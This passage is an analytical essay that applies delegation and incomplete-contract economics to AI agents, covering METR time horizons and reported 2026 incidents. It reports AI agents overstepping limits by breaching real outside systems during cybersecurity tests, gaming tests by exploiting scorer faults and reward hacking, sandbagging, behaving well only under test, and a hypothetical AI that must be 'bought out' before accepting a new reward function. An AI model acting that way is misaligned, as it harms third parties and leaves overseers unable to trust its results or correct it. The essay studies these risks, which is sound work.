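Holmström mostly considered unbroken ranges of actions, and found that the principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. The spending limits in Bergemann and colleagues' model follow this pattern. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a range is the best permitted set if the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Otherwise, the principal can sometimes do better by forbidding actions in the middle of the range. Suppose the right change to a budget is equally likely to be anything from a cut of 100 to a rise of 100, and a timid manager always wants to make only a quarter of the right change. If he may choose freely, the average squared difference between his choice and the right change is 1,875. If he may only cut by 50 or raise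 by 50, he picks the right direction and the average falls to about 833.

Holmström's principal still has a complete list: she knows every possible decision and what each is worth in every circumstance, and she needs that knowledge to find the best permitted set. But any permitted set protects her from everything outside it, including actions she has never thought of, as long as the restriction holds. A principal without a full list can therefore protect herself by permitting only the actions she understands, though she gives up whatever the agent could have achieved with the others.

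### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) let the principal permit projects she could not have listed. She does not know which projects the agent has, but she can check the features of the one he chooses. Their question came from competition policy (Armstrong and Vickers 2008, an earlier draft). An authority that reviews a merger sees only the one the firms propose, and they may have passed over another merger less profitable but better for the public.

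The economist Eric Rasmusen gives a small example in *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*. The agent always has project A, which is worth 9 to him and 10 to the principal. He also has a 70% chance of having project B, which is worth 7 to him and 100 to the principal. He can hide a project but cannot lie about its value.

| Principal's rule | What the agent proposes | Her average payoff | Her average payoff when he lacks B |
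|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | A | 10 | 10 |
| Reject A | B if he has it, otherwise nothing | 70 | 0 |
| Accept B always and A half the time | B if he has it, otherwise A | 71.5 | 5 |

If the agent has B more than one time in ten, the principal does better by always rejecting A than by accepting anything the agent proposes. Accepting A half the time is slightly better than always rejecting it, and works like the minister's promise to approve only some enlargements of the department. Armstrong and Vickers don't consider such lotteries because they find it hard to imagine a principal committing to one. Also, an agent who could propose B after a refusal would always try A first.

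In their general model, a project is worth u to the agent and v to the principal, and the principal's best rule is to accept it only if v is at least some cutoff r(u). If the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should reject some that would benefit her. She loses almost nothing by rejecting a project that is barely worth having, and the agent may then choose one that is worth much more to the principal. If the principal cares only about v, the cutoff rises with u, because an agent who is denied a project with a high u has more alternatives to fall back on.

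The principal should usually permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more of them. In one of Armstrong and Vickers's examples, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, v is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with mean μ. The cutoff is then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu).

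The figures below follow from this formula. The last column assumes that she accepts every project that benefits her.

| Average number of projects (μ) | Share of projects permitted | Her payoff under the best rule | Her payoff if she accepts any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.50 |

This principal therefore benefits when the agent has more options, but she gets most of the benefit only if she tightens her rule as his options grow. If he has to search for projects at his own expense, a strict rule makes him search less, so she may do best to accept some projects that harm her slightly.

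To find the best cutoff, the principal needs to know the odds of what each project is worth to her. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a reading list on this research, reports a 2018 proof by Kleinberg and Kleinberg that a cutoff rule based on these odds can secure at least half of what she would get on average by seeing every project and choosing for herself. Without any knowledge of the odds, no rule for a single agent can guarantee her a fixed fraction of that amount.

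The principal can still secure the value of a project she knows about. In Rasmusen's example, she could accept any project worth at least 10 to her. The agent would then propose project A or an acceptable one he liked better, so she would get at least 10 however many unlisted projects he had. She gives up none of the known project's value for this guarantee, because she can check what a project is worth before it goes ahead. Carroll's principal sees only results, so she has to give up part of the known work's value to get a guarantee.

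### What the principal has to check

A rule like this replaces the list of actions with a list of features. If the machine that repairs the oceans had to submit each method for approval, its designers would reject the catalyst only if oxygen was among the features they checked. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the principal and the agent are equally informed about the chosen project, although its outcome may still be uncertain. When the agent understands the project better than the principal does, she may be unable to check its features.

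Checking can also be expensive. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the agent may lie about a project's value and the principal has to pay to find out. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 plans works, it is worth 100 to her and each inspection costs 1. Searching alone, she would need about 500 inspections on average, so she would not start. If the agent gains from getting a plan accepted and she accepts only one that passes inspection, he names the one that works and she keeps 99. If each inspection cost 150, she would not inspect even his proposal. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if consulting the agent is free, either inspecting a single proposal or ignoring the agent, whichever is better, always secures at least a third of what the best possible policy would.

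If the principal cannot check the value of any action, she has to permit or forbid each action by name, knowing only how likely each possible value is. Hajiaghayi and Shin cite a 2024 paper which proves that no such rule can guarantee her a fixed fraction of what she would get with full information. A list of permitted commands for a coding assistant is a rule of this kind, and it is weak if the assistant is allowed to run programs it has written.

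The principal also has to keep to her rule. When an agent reports that he has no acceptable project, she will be tempted to accept one she had excluded. An agent who expects this will hide any acceptable projects he has in order to get an excluded one approved.

### Whether the restriction holds

Carlier and Davidson doubt that we can learn much about AI accidents from this literature. They write that restricting an AI system's action set means "boxing" it, or confining it so that it can affect the world only in approved ways. Economists assume that the principal can do this and do not study whether she can. A theorem about the best permitted set is therefore no evidence that a system will stay inside it.

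They are right about the theorems, but whether a restriction works is an engineering question. Developers can get evidence by trying to break out themselves or by letting the system try under supervision. They only have to ask whether anything the system does can get past a boundary they built, not what it might do anywhere in the world.

If a restriction on the agent's actions sometimes fails, the model needs another parameter, the probability of failure q. Suppose the principal gains 70 from delegating when the restriction holds and loses 10,000 when it fails. Delegating is worthwhile if 70(1 − q) exceeds 10,000q, which requires q to be below about 0.7 per cent. About 430 independent trials without a failure would give her 95 per cent confidence that q is that low. The model still applies with this addition as long as she can put limits on both q and the loss. If the loss could be far larger,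 no practical number of trials would show that q is low enough.

A system that searches better than the testers may find an escape they missed, just as it may find a way to cheat they missed. A system might also behave well in trials because it is being tested, in which case the 430 trials are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

With a permitted set, the principal need not know everything the agent can do, but the model assumes that he cannot act outside the set. Armstrong and Vickers's version also assumes that she can check every feature she cares about. A rule that the agent could break does not create a permitted set in Holmström's sense. In METR's tests, nothing prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from using methods that the task did not allow, and it sometimes used them.

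### Contracts with gaps

Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, connect permission with the second method. They treat a contract as a list of outcomes that the parties have not ruled out. The parties promise not to consider anything off the list, and bargain later over what is on it. A long list keeps them flexible but can weaken their incentive to invest beforehand. Shortening it protects that incentive but may exclude the outcome that later proves best.

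A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Economists call the right to decide what happens in the situations it does not cover a residual right of control. The owner of an asset usually has this right over its use. Maskin and Tirole's theorem implies that such rights are unimportant if the parties can forecast their payoffs and meet its other conditions. When they cannot, ownership affects what people do before a situation the contract does not cover arises.

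Suppose a printer can spend 30 learning to use a new press, and that his skill will add 50 to the value of some later job that nobody can yet describe. If the publisher owns the press, she can keep him off it until they agree on terms. If they would split the 50 equally, he would get back only 25, so he does not learn. If he owns the press, he can do the job for someone else and keep the whole 50, so he learns and gains 20. When the publisher's investment matters more than the printer's, the same reasoning favours giving her the press.

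With residual control, the parties do not need to foresee every situation when writing the contract, but whoever holds the right must notice the gap in time and be able to act on it. A publisher can usually wait until an unexpected job arrives before deciding how to handle it. The designers of the ocean-repairing machine could have kept the right to switch it off, but that would not help if they learned about the oxygen only after the reaction had begun.

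### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the reward function of an AI system is an incomplete contract. Ideally, it would give the right reward for every action in every situation, but it falls short for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers cannot think of everything, and some of what they think of takes too much work to specify. They may also have goals that no known training method can teach, much as parties to a contract may care about facts that a court cannot verify. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

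When a contract is renegotiated, a party who does well under the old terms has to be paid to give them up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might similarly have to "buy out" a highly strategic AI system before it would accept a better reward function. They also cite a model by Aghion and Tirole in which an agent makes less effort to learn about his options if the principal has the final say and the information to use it. This suggests that overseeing an AI system may reduce what it finds out or shares. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these ideas speculative because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop.

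They mainly argue that people do not rely on the written contract alone. They take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When people put it to use, a vase stands in its path. The robot's reward counts boxes and omits vases, so it knocks the vase over. If going round meant carrying one fewer box an hour, the robot would earn more under the written reward by breaking even a priceless vase.

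A worker paid only to move boxes would still walk around a vase in his path. If he broke it, he would expect to pay for the damage, lose his job or damage his reputation, and he might feel guilty. Law and shared norms have added a term to his contract that neither party wrote down, which lawyers call an implied term.

Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the right penalty depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or that the vase is sacred to those patients. They think building a community's values into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that a system learn to predict how a community would judge an action in context, and count the disapproval it expects as a loss.

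We can write this proposal as the reward minus s × p, where p is the chance that people would condemn the action and s is the weight the system gives to that chance. Suppose s is 10 and going round the vase means one fewer box, which lowers the reward by 1. If p is 0.9, the penalty for breaking the vase is 9, so the system goes round it. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies and p is 0.05, the penalty is only 0.5, so the system goes straight on and breaks the vase. The designer does not have to mention vases or emergencies for the system to make these choices.

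Implied terms therefore remove the assumption that the principal can list the harmful actions, because the agent, who knows what he is about to do, judges each action himself. Better reasoning can then make an agent safer. A system able to discover the catalyst could probably also predict that people would object to being suffocated. But the proposal assumes that the system predicts such judgements correctly and gives them more weight than its reward. It also assumes that people would have a settled judgement about the action, which is doubtful for actions that only an AI system could take.

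### Can AI systems supply implied terms?

Today's language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about blame and damage, so unlike the robot in the example, they can usually explain why a mover should not break a vase. At least in familiar situations, predicting disapproval is therefore probably an easier part of the proposal than getting a system to act on its prediction.

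METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some indirect evidence about this. Someone taking a programming test understands without being told that exploiting a fault in the test does not count as solving the problem, but the model sometimes exploited such faults. If the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, as METR believes, then the model relies partly on written terms where a conscientious employee would follow implied ones. The sandbagging experiments that Bergemann and colleagues cite also suggest this, since anyone who sets a test takes honest effort for granted.

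This evidence shows that AI systems do not supply implied terms reliably, but it does not show how often they do, because nobody counts the cases in which a system avoids a harm it was not told to avoid. Software tests may also be an unusually hard case, since training on similar tasks can reward a model for passing by any means. A direct test would give a system many tasks in which the quickest method causes some harm that the instructions do not mention. It would vary the context so that people sometimes accept the harm and sometimes condemn it, and compare what the system does with what it predicts people would think. A system that predicted condemnation and went ahead anyway would have a low s, and explaining the norm to it would not help.

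Raising s is difficult because the penalties that enforce implied terms among people do not transfer easily to AI. An employee who feels no guilt may still fear a lawsuit or losing his job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such outside penalties would be hard to apply to AI, so they look instead for a counterpart of guilt or shame that would make the system treat the prospect of condemnation as a loss in itself. Developers can try to train this in by penalising the violations they find. But this training may not correct the violations they miss, so the system might follow implied terms only where people can see what it does.

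## Whether the actions of an AI system can be listed

An AI agent built on a language model acts by producing text. Some of the text goes to a person, and some consists of tool calls, which instruct other software to do things such as open a file or send a message. A developer can describe all of these actions in advance, because the system has a fixed number of tools and each has a manual. But a system that chooses among 20 possible calls at each of 50 steps can produce about 10⁶⁵ different sequences.

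Even that figure excludes plans in which the system reacts to the responses it gets. Suppose each call can return ten different responses and the system takes only two steps. It has 20 choices for the first call and 20¹⁰ ways to choose a second call for each of the ten responses, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁴ plans.

A sequence of calls is still not an action in the economists' sense, because no manual gives its distribution over outputs or its cost to the agent. The effect of a command also depends on the computer it runs on. The same command to delete a folder can remove temporary files on one computer and the only copy of a firm's accounts on another. The number of distinct actions may be far below 10⁶⁵, since most sequences achieve nothing and many others reach the same result in a different order, but the developer cannot group sequences by their effects without first knowing what those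 effects are.

She knows even less about the cost to the agent. For a human worker the cost is mostly effort, so an employer can guess that a very tedious way of cheating will tempt few people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. Tedium will not deter an AI system unless training or a cap on computing makes long attempts costly to it. The value of a sequence to the system also depends on aims that formed in training, which the developer cannot look up.

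### New tools, better models and longer tasks

An AI system's action set can grow because the developer gives it new tools, new permissions or longer tasks, or because a better model uses the same tools.

With 20 possible calls, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 steps. Adding a twenty-first call multiplies that number by about 11, and doubling the steps to 100 raises it to about 10¹³⁰. The developer normally makes both changes herself, so she knows when her list went out of date, even if she doesn't know what the changes allow. She can also test a new tool before she connects it.

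A better model can have a larger action set even though a weak model could have produced the same text, because the action set contains only what the agent can in fact do. Someone who dials at random could reach the president's private number, but that does not make calling the president one of her options. Suppose a plan works only if all 50 steps go right. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the plan about 8 times in 100, and a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 60 times in 100. The steps and permissions are the same, but the distribution over outputs is very different. Carlier and Davidson expect this kind of growth, which is the hardest to list because the developer's record of tools and permissions does not change.

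Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that much of the recent advance probably comes from added software, such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work. METR's figures cannot settle the disagreement, because METR always tests a model together with software that gives it tools and manages its steps. If Marcus is right, developers can at least tell when much of the growth occurred, but they still cannot list the new actions, because what a tool adds depends on the model that uses it.

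### METR's time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. On this curve, the chance that the system completes a task that takes people t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

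METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Measurements later that year soon reached the limits of that set.

| Month (2026) | Model | 50% horizon | Interval or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | About 16 hours | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks |
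| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating | 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle figure |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | METR had added longer tasks |

The interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures for estimating an upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The results also became more sensitive to the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

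METR published its November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a press article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time also need not mean steady growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For these systems,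 tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, and beyond that, difficulty rises with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why task length is only an indirect sign

A system that completes a two-day task has at least one way of doing it. Its time horizon does not measure how many other ways it has, or what else it could do with the same tools. It also doesn't measure how long the system can act by itself, because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not the system.

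The 50 per cent threshold is also too high for a principal who worries about unlisted actions, although Marcus objects that it is too low for an employer, who needs work that succeeds nearly every time. The agent who sent in old work did most of the damage with a trick that passed one time in twenty. If b is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon has a one-in-twenty chance of completing tasks that take people 228 hours, or 19 times as long. That calculation extrapolates far beyond any task METR used, so the figure can't be trusted, but a system can certainly do more things occasionally than it can do half the time.

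METR's tasks leave out some conditions in which unlisted actions might appear. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR on how its tasks differ from real work: software scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents. An agent that can ask another for help may have options that neither has alone.

Growth is also uneven. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone inside the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing certain kinds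 of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this sort to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real work that AI can do. He has a good case about work, but an agent that fails at its assigned task still has other options and may start looking for them.

### Incidents in which agents under test acted on outside systems

In 2026, two developers running cybersecurity evaluations reported that AI agents had gone outside the bounds of the tests. In these evaluations, a system tries to break into computers set up for the purpose.

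The largest case came from OpenAI, whose agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, in July. The models were running under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, in three separate evaluations, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The companies had failed to anticipate the following:

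- OpenAI, July: agents in separate environments, about 1,200 of them in one week, would communicate without permission and reach another company's systems.
- Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7: an invented target company shared its name with a real one, which the model could reach and took to be its target.
- Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5: something the model made for the exercise would run on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company it had not targeted.
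- Anthropic, an internal research model: when it could not reach its assigned target, the model would look for another outside the exercise.

The evidence comes mostly from companies describing their own failures, but the OpenAI case also had an outside review, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI. The opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Those terms could have caused the reviewers to miss problems, but they cast less doubt on what the reviewers found, since OpenAI had little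 reason to let them exaggerate.

### Unforeseen, or foreseen and thought to be blocked?

These incidents show that developers' lists contained errors. They are evidence of unawareness only if the developers had never considered the possibility, and for the most part they had. Developers seal off a test environment because they have thought that something might get out. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. Neither company knew that the models had access. Anthropic had considered a model reaching the internet and wrongly believed it impossible.

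Dekel and colleagues propose testing whether an empty remark about a possibility would change someone's decision, and their test gives the same answer. Telling Anthropic's staff in June that a model might or might not reach the internet would have added nothing to what they had already considered. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July did change their behaviour, and they began their review two days later, but the disclosure was evidence that such things happen, which gave them a reason to consider the possibility more likely.

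OpenAI's case is less clear. Its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI could not have listed the particular sequence of actions. But it had foreseen the kind of action well enough to build an environment meant to prevent it. The communication between agents is the best candidate for real unawareness. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents had communicated "in unexpected ways" as early as May. That could mean that nobody had thought of agents contacting one another, or only that nobody had foreseen how they would do it.

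By July, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Economic models treat the principal as one person, who either has a possibility in mind or does not. In a company, one employee may have seen an action that the colleague setting up the next test has never heard of. The company's list of possible actions then has a gap in practice, even though every item is in somebody's files.

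The agents' purposes were also familiar. Greenblatt and the METR reviewers found that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating, a large-scale form of reward hacking. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models were trying to do the exercise, and mostly believed, mistakenly, that the real systems they found were part of it. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than a failure of the models' aims. Anthropic is judging its own product here, and its view fits only part of the evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on.

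In Anthropic's cases, both the principal and the agent were wrong about what an action would do. Principal-agent models rarely allow for this, since they usually assume that at least the agent understands his options.

Most of the failures in 2026 were restrictions that did not hold, which a developer can represent with a probability of failure. They are weaker evidence for the kind of accident Carlier and Davidson describe. Anthropic also writes that it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what [they are] capable of". A developer who says this knows that she does not know everything the model can do, which puts her in the position of Carroll's principal. She can still be wrong to trust a particular restriction.

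### Human employees have unlisted actions too

A person at the same keyboard can type the same 10⁶⁵ sequences, and no employer has tried to list them, so the size of the number cannot be what makes AI different. Employers cope without a list because they know the kinds of things employees do, and the incidents of 2026 mostly belong to kinds that computer security staff know well. This similarity is the main difficulty for anyone who takes up Hanson's challenge to show that unawareness about AI differs in type or scale from unawareness about people.

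Tests and records also add to the list of known actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious. A developer with such a log would be more like an insurer with records of past claims.

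In many respects AI systems still have fewer options than an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in its November update METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

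The opposing case is weaker on tests than it looks, because a test adds an action to the list only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and it found them in July, once it went looking. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Such events can also be rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a developer would need some 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. (The rate is only a rough guide, since four of the six runs came from a single evaluation.)

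Delegating to AI systems already differs in some ways from delegating to people. Claude Mythos 5 went to such lengths in its exercise that Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised it was no longer an exercise. A person could have taken the same action but would likely have stopped. Developers also run many copies of a system at once, so an unlisted action that one copy finds can spread to the rest. The copies do not all behave alike, however, and one OpenAI agent concluded that another's actions were malicious and took no part.

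Experience with an AI system also goes out of date faster than experience with a human agent. What a firm has learned from watching an accountant for ten years will still hold next year. By Lee's account, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which came out two months earlier. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues more generally that AI no longer has the "stable, well-understood limitations" it once had. Planners could once count on AI systems being unable to reliably recognise an object in a picture. Today, he writes, AI systems may soon be able to do almost anything a person can do, which leaves policymakers with risks that nobody can yet observe.

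These are large differences of degree. They would be differences in kind if the methods that let employers manage without a full list of actions stopped working for AI.

### What evidence would show a difference in kind

Employers rely mainly on surprises becoming rarer over time. In the first year of a new job, they may discover several ways of doing it badly that nobody had thought of, but by the tenth year they discover few. To find out whether AI systems are similar, a developer could list, before each release, every kind of harmful action she thinks possible, including those she believes she has blocked. Somebody outside the company would then check whether each later incident was of a kind on the list.

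A statistical method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a log held 60 incidents and 12 kinds had occurred only once, the chance would be about one in five. The method assumes that incidents keep coming from the same source, so it can help test whether the record from one generation of models applies to the next. Suppose the estimate from one generation's log is that a fifth of the next 50 incidents will be of new kinds, but with the next generation half of them are. The old record would then be a poor guide to the new agent. If the estimate held, or the share of new kinds fell from one generation to the next, AI systems would look much more like employees.

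The result depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. "Acts on an outside system" would cover every incident of 2026, while an exact description of the commands would make each one unique. A sensible rule is to count two incidents as the same kind if the precaution that would have stopped one would also have stopped the other. By that rule, Anthropic's three incidents are the same kind, because cutting the internet connection would have prevented them all. OpenAI's incident is a different kind, because its agents broke through a barrier that was in place.

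Reviewers could also compare AI systems with people directly, because METR already pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They could count how often each group's records show it reaching the goal, or trying to, by a route the task's designers had not listed. If people did this as often as AI systems and in as many ways, the unlisted routes would only show that the designers' lists were short. If the AI systems' routes were more varied, and the gap widened with each new model while the tools stayed the same, that would be evidence of the growth Carlier and Davidson predict.

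Neither study would establish how bad an unlisted action could be, which matters more to Carroll's guarantee than the number of unlisted actions. Researchers can use a log with no disasters to bound how often disasters happen, but not how severe they could be.

The studies would also have to include a search for kinds of action that nobody suspects. Anthropic searched for runs in which a model had reached the internet, and a search like that cannot find actions unrelated to the internet. Reviewers would have to spend some of their time reading randomly chosen runs without instructions about what to look for.
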